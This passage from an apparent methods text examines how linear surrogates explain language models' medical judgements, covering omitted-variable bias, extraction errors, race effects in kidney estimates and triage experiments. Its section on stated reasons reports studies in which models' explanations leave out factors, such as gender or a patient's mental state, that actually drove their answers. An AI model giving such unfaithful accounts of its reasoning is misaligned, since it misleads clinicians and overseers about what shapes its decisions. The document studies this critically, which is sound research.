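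Structure coefficients are more stable than ordinary ones, but they don't show whether the equation uses a feature or the feature is only correlated with one it uses. If an equation uses only feature 1, and feature 2 has a correlation of 0.6 with feature 1, then feature 2 has a structure coefficient of 0.6 despite having a weight of zero.

It is often better to combine near-duplicates into one feature and report their joint effect. A researcher can find unstable coefficients by refitting the surrogate to many random resamples of the cases. *φ-Table* (2025) recommends reporting this check next to fidelity, which would not reveal the instability.

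### Patients who could not exist

Han and colleagues drew every feature independently, which avoids collinearity but produces some implausible patients. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) criticise a similar practice, in which researchers shuffle one feature's values among the cases and record how a model's predictions change. If the data include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes the model assess some pregnant men.

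Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on artificial data in which they knew each feature's true weight. Two of the ten features had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, shuffling made those two look more important than three other features with the same weight. The training data contained almost no cases where the two features had very different values, so the models had to extrapolate when shuffling created such cases. Linear models ranked the features correctly. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes ways of shuffling that keep the new cases close to the original distribution.

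A language model's training data presumably also contains few descriptions of patients like those Han and colleagues simulated with an HbA1c in the diabetic range but no diabetes. The model may treat such a patient as having undiagnosed diabetes, treat the contradiction as a typing error, or ignore one of the two facts. If it treats the patient as having undiagnosed diabetes, the words "no diabetes" will make little difference to its answer, and these patients will pull the coefficient for diabetes towards zero. The coefficient would then be a poor guide to how the model assesses real patients.

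With simulated patients, a researcher can keep the overlap realistic and generate a larger sample to make the estimates precise. In the blood sugar example, 20,000 patients would reduce the standard error from 2.1 to 0.2 points even at a correlation of 0.98. It also helps to add patients who are unusual but possible, such as people whose diabetes is so well controlled that their HbA1c is normal.

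### What the list leaves out

Suppose a target model's answer is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, but the researcher's list contains only x₁. We can split x₂ into a part that moves with x₁ and a remainder r that is uncorrelated with it:

x₂ = d·x₁ + r.

Substituting this into the model's answer gives

(b₁ + b₂d)x₁ + b₂r.

The surrogate's coefficient for x₁ is therefore b₁ + b₂d instead of b₁. The difference, b₂d, is the *omitted-variable bias*. It is zero if the model doesn't use x₂ or if the two features are uncorrelated.

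Suppose a model adds 15 points for a swollen leg and 20 points if the doctor writes that a clot seems likely. Doctors write this in 70% of notes that mention a swollen leg and in 20% of the others, so d is 0.5. If the list includes leg swelling but not the doctor's suspicion, the coefficient for leg swelling is 15 + 20 × 0.5 = 25 points.

Clinical notes contain many such influences. *MedRedFlag* (2026) describes language models that accept a diagnosis assumed in the question. If someone asks about lymphoma, a model may discuss lymphoma without first addressing whether the symptoms suggest something else.

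A writer who knows the diagnosis can also reveal it without naming it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, had four language models choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for the same emergency patients. The models were right 25.4% of the time when they read what was on record at arrival, and 45.3% of the time when they read the history in the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diagnoses from both texts left the gap at about 20 points. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because the arrival records lacked the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside. Still, deleting a diagnosis from the notes, as Kashyap and colleagues did, may not be enough to hide it.

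Tone also affects models' answers. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) retold 1,000 examination cases in a clinical voice and in two patients' voices, keeping the original facts. Twelve models were on average 9.6 percentage points less accurate with the patients' voices, although those versions were also longer and often added details. In one case, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease when the clinical version read "no hallucinations". When the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations. A correct feature list would code hallucinations as absent in both versions, so the surrogate would give both the same output. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) similarly found that changes of style and gender affected models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'.

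The order of the facts can matter even when the facts are the same. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), models received a case in stages and could wait before answering. When laboratory results came early, the models answered immediately 75.0% of the time, compared with 13.9% when the same results came later. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found that models judging the urgency of emergency patients did no better with further evidence than with the patient's main complaint alone. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added either repeated evidence or irrelevant text to the same cases. Neither addition contained new diagnostic information, but the models' next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

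### A test for missing features

Tan and colleagues' test for missing features needs the target model's scores and the true outcomes for the same people. They fit one equation to the scores and another to the outcomes, using the same features. If a missing feature affects both the scores and the outcomes, the residuals of the two equations should tend to be positively correlated. The test is closely related to C in the lens model, which is the correlation between the two equations' residuals.

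For COMPAS, the reoffending score, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For three other risk scores, it never went above 0.03. Tan and colleagues also found COMPAS hard to imitate. The typical error of a linear surrogate was 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 10, and neither random forests nor additive models with interactions got below 2. Adding data on another 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a lack of data was probably not the main problem. Tan and colleagues concluded that the data, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county, probably lacked features that COMPAS uses.

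A correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 is weak evidence by itself, since two equations can also make similar errors because both miss the same curve or interaction. The poor fit of the flexible surrogates makes that explanation less likely here. The test also can't detect a feature that influences the target model but is unrelated to the outcome. For example, if the model responds to how a patient speaks, and this is unrelated to the disease, the errors will be uncorrelated. To find such an influence, the researcher has to rewrite the notes without changing the facts and query the model again.

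### Hiding a protected attribute

Omitted-variable bias can also hide discrimination. If a model uses race and the researcher leaves race out of the surrogate, features correlated with race, such as income or place of residence, take over much of its weight. The surrogate then makes the model appear to rely on income.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether such explanations mislead people. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and wrote three explanations of it as if-then rules. They showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

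| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation without any of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with criminal history but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are very large. All three explanations were highly faithful, so the students could not have detected the problem from fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. If two features always have the same value and the model uses only the prohibited one, an explanation that uses the other will match every prediction. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) halved the apparent unfairness of several models on ordinary data,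 using logistic-regression surrogates, while keeping fidelity above 81% on one dataset and at least 90% on three others.

A linear surrogate can hide the effect of a missing feature even when the features are sampled independently. If Han and colleagues had left race out of their kidney equation, no other feature could have taken over its weight. The intercept and residuals would instead have absorbed Claude's 23% increase for Black patients.

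Tan and colleagues therefore deliberately include protected attributes in the surrogate, even if the target model doesn't receive them, because a model can learn the same bias from correlated features. Including them doesn't necessarily produce false alarms. When they trained a surrogate of a Chicago police risk score on 16 features, it assigned no importance to the eight that the police said the score did not use, which included race and sex.

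### When extraction errors make an unused feature look important

The Chicago features came from a database. Features extracted from text contain more errors, which can cause the surrogate to give weight to a feature that the target model ignores.

Suppose the target model's answer is exactly equal to feature 1. The model doesn't use feature 2, which has a correlation of 0.6 with feature 1. Both have a variance of 1. Extraction adds random error to feature 1, and the extracted values have a *reliability* of 0.8, meaning that 80% of their variance comes from the true values. Their variance is therefore 1/0.8 = 1.25. Least squares then requires

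1.25b₁ + 0.6b₂ = 1

0.6b₁ + b₂ = 0.6.

The left sides contain the variances and covariance of the recorded features, and the right sides contain their covariances with the model's answer. The solution is b₁ = 0.64/0.89 = 0.72 and b₂ = 0.15/0.89 = 0.17. Feature 2 gets a positive weight because it helps predict the part of feature 1 that the extraction got wrong.

| Correlation between the features | Weight of feature 1 (used) | Weight of feature 2 (unused) | R² |
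|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.89 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the unused feature looks more important than the one the model uses, yet R² is higher than in the other rows. Even a surrogate fitted to a million notes would give the same wrong weights, with very small standard errors.

### Silence and denial

Extraction often codes fever as 0 both when a note records "no fever" and when it doesn't mention fever, although the two mean different things. Kashyap and colleagues' prompt defined "No" to mean that the note neither mentioned nor suggested the feature. Lee and colleagues asked how much a person expressed each symptom, with 0 meaning "not at all", so a person who never mentioned sleep could get the same score as one who reported sleeping well.

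In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a finding adds 1.10 to the log-odds if it is present and subtracts 0.69 if it is absent, so its coefficient is 1.79. If the note doesn't mention the finding, the log-odds should not change. If half of the zeros in the finding's column come from notes that don't mention it, the zeros contribute −0.35 on average, and the coefficient falls to 1.45. The coefficient then depends partly on how often doctors write down negative findings. Using two columns, one for "present" and one for "explicitly denied", solves the problem. Their coefficients would be 1.10 and −0.69, with "not mentioned" as the reference.

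### How well language models extract features

The largest recent comparison is *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, by Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026). It tested how well 46 language models could identify which of 29 conditions each patient had, using 380 notes from two American hospitals. The measure was the *F1 score*, which combines *precision*, the share of reported conditions that are correct, with *recall*, the share of actual conditions that the model reports. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a precision of 69.7%, a recall of 75.6% and an F1 score of 72.5%. Results varied a lot by condition. Claude and GPT models had F1 scores of about 93% for high blood pressure but only about 77% for drug abuse. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these and may well do better.

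An extractor with high recall can still distort the surrogate's coefficients if many of the conditions it reports are wrong. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared models' extractions with a manual review of the charts of 10,659 adults in Calgary. Llama 3.2 3B found 97% of the conditions, but only 40% of those it reported were correct. Suppose a target model adds 20 points to its answer when a patient has a condition. If only 40% of the patients coded as having the condition really do, the model's answers for them are on average 8 points higher, and the surrogate's coefficient is about 8.

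Kashyap and colleagues found that GPT-4 had an accuracy of 0.86 over the ten features they checked, but it coded one patient as forgetful because she didn't know which medications she took at home. It also missed the likely low energy of a 74-year-old with a high fever, malaise and vomiting. A feature can also fail less obviously, by hardly varying. In the depression study, Llama gave 137 of 140 people the same score for self-focused language, 8 out of 10, so a coefficient for that feature would depend on the other three people.

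### When one model both extracts and diagnoses

If the target model also extracts the features, its misreadings can affect both the features and the diagnosis used in the regression. Suppose the model misreads the sentence about phantoms and spirits as a report of hallucinations, codes hallucinations as present, and then diagnoses Lewy body dementia. The surrogate will fit this case well and correctly show that the model associates hallucinations with that diagnosis, but the misreading won't be visible in the surrogate.

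Extraction errors that are unrelated to the target model's answers usually shrink the coefficient of a feature the model uses. If the target model makes the same errors when it answers, the coefficient may not shrink and can even be too large. This may have happened when GPT-4o both coded disfluencies and voted on dementia diagnoses. Shared errors can also raise R², so a surrogate may fit better with the target model's own codes than with correct ones.

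A model does not always repeat its misreadings. When Singh and colleagues had models rewrite patients' accounts as clinical vignettes before answering, the loss of accuracy fell by about half. Using a different model for extraction should reduce the overlap in errors further, but Mukherjee and colleagues point out that an ambiguous phrase could mislead several models in the same way. Detecting these shared errors requires a comparison with human coding.

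### Double coding and corrections

In *double coding*, two people independently code a random sample of the notes, without seeing the machine's codes or the target model's answers, and then resolve their disagreements. A second coder is needed because people make mistakes too. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that a model's values matched routinely collected data 83.8% of the time, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues had only one person label each note, so they could not measure how often two people agreed.

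The sample also has to be large enough. Kashyap and colleagues checked about 20 notes per feature, which gives an accuracy of 0.5 a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.27 to 0.73. Rare findings need more notes, since 200 notes contain only about ten examples of a finding that 5% of patients have. Software can make checking easier by showing where each value came from, as in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, where clinicians corrected a model's values next to the passages it cited. But coders who see the machine's answer may accept it, so such checking can't replace independent coding.

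A researcher can then use the checked sample to correct the surrogate. In the worked example, the average squared difference between the extracted and correct values would be about 0.25, the variance of the extraction error. Subtracting this from 1.25 changes the first equation to b₁ + 0.6b₂ = 1, which gives the correct solution, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.

This subtraction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to the target model's answers. Errors in yes-or-no features depend on the true value, because a true 1 can only be miscoded as 0. Errors are also related to the target model's answers when it and the machine coder misread a note in the same way. A more general correction is to fit the surrogate to the checked sample twice, once with the human codes and once with the machine's, and add the difference in coefficients (human minus machine) to the coefficients from all the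 notes. If the sample gave coefficients of 1 and 0 with human codes but 0.72 and 0.17 with machine codes, the researcher would add 0.28 to the first coefficient and subtract 0.17 from the second.

The general correction works for any pattern of error if the sample is random and the human codes are right. However, it needs enough checked notes to fit the whole equation. Two hundred notes would be plenty for a surrogate with five features, but with the same number of notes, a regression on all 254 of Kashyap and colleagues' statements would have no unique solution.

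## What coefficients show about causal reasoning

In the kidney experiment, GPT-4's estimates of the filtration rate were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for White patients with the same age, sex and creatinine. Han and colleagues describe such coefficients as measures of how much language models "perceive" each variable. "Perceive" is ambiguous, so a reader might take the 15.3% as support for any of four claims.

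| Claim | In the kidney example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the feature in the prompt changes the answer | Writing "Black" instead of "White" raises GPT-4's estimate | Answers to prompts that differ only in this word |
| The model's internal computation uses the feature | GPT-4 represents the patient's race and adjusts its estimate for it | Changes made inside the model |
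| The model reasons with a causal picture of the disease | GPT-4 has an account of how muscle, creatinine and kidneys affect one another | Questions on which cause and correlation give different answers |
| The feature causes the disease in patients | Being Black makes the kidneys filter faster | Studies of patients |

Han and colleagues assigned race to their simulated patients at random, so the 15.3% coefficient is strong evidence about how the word "Black" changes GPT-4's answers. It is much weaker evidence about how GPT-4 arrives at those answers, and it is not evidence about kidneys. Medical societies have abandoned the race adjustment, so the coefficient is medically wrong even though it describes a real effect on GPT-4's answers.

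### Changing the prompt changes the answer

Let Y(Black, z) be the logarithm of the model's answer for a patient described as Black, with all other facts in the prompt equal to z. The average effect of the word is the average of

Y(Black, z) − Y(White, z)

over all the cases. In a medical trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so researchers compare two groups. A language model doesn't have this limitation, because a researcher can send both versions of a prompt and subtract the answers. Han and colleagues used the group method. Since they drew race independently of age, sex and creatinine, the patients described as Black and as White had the same other facts on average. The difference between the two groups' average answers therefore estimates the average effect of the word.

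This reasoning holds even if the surrogate fits poorly. If a feature is independent of all the others, its least-squares coefficient is the difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups, apart from sampling error. That remains true if the model responds to creatinine along a curve that the equation misses. A surrogate with an R² of 0.3 can therefore give a correct average effect if the inputs are random, but without random inputs the effect can be wrong even at an R² of 1.

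Suppose a hospital laboratory calculates a filtration rate with the 2009 formula and prints it next to every creatinine result, and a language model reading the notes repeats the printed number. A surrogate with the formula's own features and shape would fit perfectly and have a race multiplier of 1.159. Yet replacing "Black" with "White" in a note wouldn't change the model's answer, because the printed number would still be there. Adding the printed number as a feature wouldn't help, since its logarithm is an exact weighted sum of the other columns and the regression would have no single best equation. Editing a few notes would show whether the model uses the patient's stated race or the printed number, which no quantity of unedited notes could do.

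In general, a coefficient estimated from unedited notes equals the feature's effect only if there is no omitted-variable bias and the equation has the right functional form. Researchers can avoid these assumptions and keep the text realistic by taking real notes and randomly setting the feature in each one.

Even a randomised coefficient is an average over particular prompts. Gemini's race multiplier of 1.008 could mean that the model ignored race, or that it raised the estimate by 15% for half of the patients and lowered it by about 12% for the other half. Han and colleagues' kidney prompts contained only four facts about the patient, including race, and such a short list may itself suggest that race belongs in the calculation. The effect of race could be smaller in a long note that mentions it once.

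### The ChatGPT Health experiment

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, changed inputs systematically to test a product that millions of people use. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health service for the public, in January 2026. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, one for every combination of four factors:

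- the patient's race (Black or White)
- the patient's sex
- whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance
- whether the patient passed on a misleading opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious"

ChatGPT Health answered each of the 960 prompts once, on a scale from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Every combination of the four factors occurred once for each vignette, so the factors were uncorrelated with each other and with the medical facts. Like random assignment, this balance protects against mistaking one feature's effect for another's.

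Only the misleading opinions had a significant effect, and only in the vignettes where doctors considered two adjacent levels acceptable. In those vignettes, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 answers with a misleading opinion and in 8 of 240 without one. Shifts were four times as common with the opinion, and the odds ratio calculated from these totals is about 4.5. The reported odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). It is much larger because it comes from a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each vignette, so it describes the change in odds within a single vignette.

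The direction of the effect is less clear. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 of 40, and the 40 include 8 shifts that occurred without a misleading opinion. Some of the opinions were also false alarms, so a single odds ratio averages over statements that should push the answer in opposite directions.

For race, the experiment found neither an effect nor good evidence against one. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients (19 of 112 answers) and 14.3% of White patients (16 of 112). The data are compatible with anything from a rate 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to one 14 points higher. The whole difference comes from one vignette, which describes diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and includes laboratory results. For that vignette, the advice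 was not urgent enough for 4 of 8 Black patients and 1 of 8 White patients, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Han and colleagues could measure race effects to within half a percentage point because they used 20,000 prompts and an answer on a continuous scale.

The experiment also shows how an average effect can hide opposite ones. Adding objective findings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% in the vignettes with one correct level. For patients who could safely stay at home, it cut the share of unnecessarily urgent recommendations from 95.3% to 34.4%. For emergencies, the share of recommendations that were not urgent enough rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, though this increase could be due to chance. A surrogate with one coefficient for "objective findings" would show a general benefit.

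The clearest effect in the study reflects how the system behaves, but it is medically wrong, as with the race multiplier. When a patient reported suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Normal blood tests don't make such a patient safer. The banner is also a platform feature, so a separate filter may control it. If so, the effect describes the product rather than the language model's reasoning.

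All of these results come from one prompt template, which required the recommendation to be a single letter and did not allow clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 basic vignettes to six other models in several formats. The table shows how often the models recommended less urgent care than D for the four emergency vignettes.

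| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | One letter only | 20.8% |

All the free-text answers that fell short on the rewritten cases were scored C, typically because the model advised the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. Much of the difference between formats therefore comes from forcing such conditional advice into one of four categories, and a coefficient fitted to these letters would partly reflect the scoring.

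In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the effects of race, sex, obstacles and opinions also depended on the model. Two emergency vignettes without test results had 16 variants each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 7 variants of one vignette and 9 of the other. Claude's recommendations varied most when the prompt contained a misleading opinion.

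### The model's computation uses the feature

If changing one word changes the answer, something in the model's computation must respond to that word, but the change doesn't show what. GPT-4 might retrieve the old race-based formula and apply part of it. It might associate Black patients with greater muscle mass, which was once a common justification for the adjustment. Or it might reproduce the pattern in the many laboratory reports that printed a higher number for Black patients. Any of these could produce a multiplier of 1.153, so the surrogate is paramorphic in Hoffman's sense.

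A coefficient near zero also doesn't show how the model reaches its predictions. Han and colleagues recommend surrogates as a "red-flag indicator" but warn that finding no flag doesn't prove the model is unbiased, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong features or too simple an equation.

Evidence about how the model reaches its prediction has to come from inside the model. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in three small open models, using the same triage vignettes. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell whether a case was an emergency. The table gives the probe's AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) for prompts that asked for a letter.

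| Model | While reading the case | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.871 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 0.525 |

All three models had information about urgency while they read the case. When Qwen3-8B chose its answer letter, the probe could no longer detect any, although the information might still have been there in a form this kind of probe can't detect.

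A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's internal activity, not that the model uses it. The patient's race, for example, is written in every kidney prompt, so a probe could probably recover it even from a model whose estimates ignored race. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change that activity and see whether the answer changes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did this in Gemma 3 4B for components associated with the answer format, and at most 2 of 60 answers changed. They did not alter the urgency signal itself, so its role remains unknown.

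The equivalent test for race would keep the word "Black" in the prompt, replace the model's internal representation of it with the one for "White", and check whether the estimate falls by 13% (1/1.153 is about 0.87). Outside researchers can't run this test on the three models Han and colleagues studied, because those models are available only through an API.

### Stated reasons as a substitute

When a model's internals are unavailable, asking it for its reasons is not a reliable way to confirm what the coefficients suggest, because those reasons can omit factors that affect its answers. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated reasons with the effects of editing their inputs. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 was asked which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates'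 genders and left everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

For the medical test they took 30 licensing-examination questions that describe a patient. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrote the question with one concept removed. The target model answered each version 50 times. The effect of removing a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers,

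Σ P(y | edited) × ln [P(y | edited) / P(y | original)],

where the sum runs over the answer options y. It is zero if the answers don't change. If they go from a 90–10 split between two options to a 60–40 split, it is 0.31.

Matton and colleagues then measured how often the model's explanations cited each concept as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these citation rates and the concepts' effects. A score of 1 means the model cites concepts in proportion to their influence.

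| Model | Faithfulness | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but all three scores are well below 1. One question describes a 19-year-old with signs of anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it, while they always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

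These effects differ from a surrogate's coefficients in two ways. The divergence has no sign, so it measures how much a concept matters but not in which direction. Removing a fact also differs from replacing it. In a separate test on social bias, GPT-4o almost always declined to say whether a rich or a low-income man was "generally incompetent", but often picked one when the question didn't mention wealth. Swapping which man was rich had a much smaller effect. Similarly, mentioning race at all might change a kidney estimate, and Han and colleagues' multiplier wouldn't capture this effect because every prompt stated a race. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, since the model may infer the missing fact from those that remain.

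LAMP, a local method from Chen and colleagues, fits a linear equation that predicts a model's probabilities from the weights of its stated reasons. Across four models and three datasets of film reviews and potentially harmful text, the average R² was between 0.16 and 0.42, so the equation left most of the variation in the probabilities unexplained. Chen and colleagues point out that the fit is worst where the model is nearly certain, because its predictions barely change there and there is little variation to explain.

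They also had the models rewrite texts to give some reasons more emphasis and others less, and used the equations to predict the new probabilities. The typical error ranged from 7 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. The equations usually did better than the alternatives they tried, but they did not try the simplest one, predicting that a slightly edited text keeps its original probability.

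The medical part of the study used 13 published gastroenterology cases. Three gastroenterologists judged which way each finding should count, and Chen and colleagues compared these judgements with the signs of the coefficients.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini with the physicians | 0.697 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku with the physicians | 0.645 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the physicians | 0.624 |
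| Mistral Large with the physicians | 0.461 |
| Physicians with one another | 0.635 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' outputs contain a signal at least as valid as the physicians' own judgements. Thirteen cases are too few to establish that, and agreement with physicians tests only whether the listed reasons are medically plausible. A model could list reasons that any gastroenterologist would accept and still reach its diagnosis another way. Chen and colleagues write that the linear equation "should not be used to explain the underlying mechanisms". LAMP also can't detect an influence the model doesn't list. If GPT-4 left race out of its reasons for a kidney estimate, race would have no coefficient, even if it affected the estimate.

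### The model has a causal picture of the disease

Creatinine comes from muscle, and its level in the blood can rise for reasons other than poor filtration, such as a large meal of cooked meat shortly before the blood test. In GPT-4's surrogate, doubling creatinine above the normal range lowers the estimated filtration rate by 52%. If the prompt mentions such a meal, a model that reasons causally should lower its estimate less than usual, because the meal could account for some of the creatinine. This inference is called explaining away, and a model that had learned only the correlation would not make it. Han and colleagues' coefficients are compatible with either kind of model, because none of their prompts mentioned another cause of high creatinine. A model might also have memorised this exception, so a convincing test would need many such cases, including unfamiliar ones.

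In *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026) use statistics to try to infer causal links from a model's answers. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to compare three invented patients. Suppose Patient 1's lungs transfer gas into the blood slightly worse than average, Patient 2's slightly better, and Patient 3's exactly as well as average. Patient 3 is then equally similar to the other two. If the prompt adds that Patient 3 smoked heavily, a model that associates smoking with poor gas transfer should rate Patient 3 as more similar to Patient 1.

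The researchers varied both values for Patient 3 and fitted a logistic regression to the choices:

log-odds of choosing Patient 2 = β₀ + β₁ × (gas transfer) + β₂ × (smoking).

The ratio β₂/β₁ measures how much gas transfer is equivalent to one unit of smoking in the model's predictions. The researchers then swapped the roles of the two variables and calculated the ratio again. Under their assumptions, the product of the two ratios is the square of the correlation implicit in the model's predictions. These estimates were more consistent than the model's direct answers, which typically had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 when the researchers asked for a correlation 50 times.

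The causal step uses *invariant causal prediction*. If smoking causes poor gas transfer, the regression of gas transfer on its causes should be the same in every population, even if some populations smoke more. A mere correlation is more likely to change. Kabus and colleagues created three populations for each of two diseases by adding a description to the prompt, such as patients of an urban clinic with a long history of smoking. For each outcome, they tested every combination of three possible causes. They accepted a combination if its slopes did not differ significantly between populations (p above 0.05), and kept only the causes that were in every accepted combination. This left five links, three for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and two for multiple sclerosis.

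| Proposed cause | Outcome | p-value, this cause alone | Highest p-value, another cause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Gas transfer in the lungs | 0.720 | below 0.001 |
| Fine-particle air pollution | Total lung capacity | 0.052 | 0.038 |
| Body mass index | Resistance of the small airways | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| Volume of certain brain lesions | Disability score | 0.579 | 0.048 |
| GFAP, a protein in the blood | Hand function | 0.539 | below 0.001 |

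Three of the five links, those for air pollution, body mass index and brain lesions, could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated. A link would have disappeared if the other cause had also passed the 0.05 threshold, because the accepted combinations would then have had no member in common. For these three links, the other cause missed the threshold by 0.012 or less.

The method also failed to link smoking with the standard measure of airway obstruction, the share of a full breath that a person can blow out in the first second. Kabus and colleagues attribute this to the method being conservative. But the test rejected all seven combinations of causes for this outcome. If the list had contained the true causes and the assumptions had held, at least one combination should have passed.

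Even the strongest link doesn't show which variable is the cause. With a single cause and standardised variables, the slope equals the correlation, which is the same in both directions. The test for smoking and gas transfer would have given the same p-value if poor gas transfer caused smoking. The researchers set the direction when they decided in advance which variables could be causes.

There is a further reason to doubt that the answers reflect one coherent picture of the disease. If one variable has correlations a and b with two others, the correlation between those two must be at least

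ab − √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²).

In the COPD results, gas transfer has a correlation of 0.67 with the obstruction measure and 0.75 with total lung capacity. The correlation between the obstruction measure and total lung capacity must therefore be at least 0.01, but the estimate is −0.55, so no group of patients could have all three correlations. Either the model's answers are inconsistent with one another, or the conversion from slopes to correlations is wrong. Kabus and colleagues acknowledge that this conversion depends on their assumptions.

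They describe the links as candidates and the associations as implied by the model, not observed in patients. The evidence doesn't support a stronger causal claim. The experiment shows that the model's comparisons follow smooth, mostly plausible patterns and change with the population in the prompt. A few associations were stable across three descriptions. A model that reasons about causes might produce that stability, but so might one that had learned which correlations are usually strong.

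A simpler approach is to ask the model for causal effects directly. In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven diagrams in which arrows show which variables affect which. They asked the models for a linear equation for each variable and compared the coefficients with published values. One diagram concerned cachexia, a wasting syndrome, but most of the others covered non-medical subjects such as household spending and the stock market.

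The three larger models gave different coefficients from run to run, even at temperature zero. On the score for correctly ranking the effects in the cachexia diagram by size, the averages over 25 runs were 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.64 for GPT-5.4, 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B.

Yamaoka and colleagues also added false arrows to the spending diagram, one at a time. If a model reasoned correctly about the subject, the false arrow's coefficient should be near zero and the other coefficients should not change. Instead, the coefficients of three models moved further from the published values. GPT-5.4's moved closer, and its error fell by about half for three of the four false arrows. This is no more reassuring, because false information shouldn't improve an answer. The researchers advise against using language models to estimate causal effects for clinical decisions.

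The published values are regression coefficients, and they measure causal effects only if the diagrams are right. A model could also reproduce every coefficient correctly without using any of them when it assesses a patient, as with the Geneva checklist. A researcher could check for this by asking a model how much race should change a kidney estimate, then using randomised prompts to measure the multiplier it applies. If the model answered "not at all" and the multiplier was 1.15, its answer would not be a reliable description of its behaviour.

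### The feature causes the disease

Only studies of patients can support this claim, and a surrogate is not fitted to patient data. Agreement between models adds little support. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave higher filtration rates for Black patients, but they presumably learned from many of the same textbooks, articles and laboratory reports. If those texts repeat an error, both models can reproduce it.

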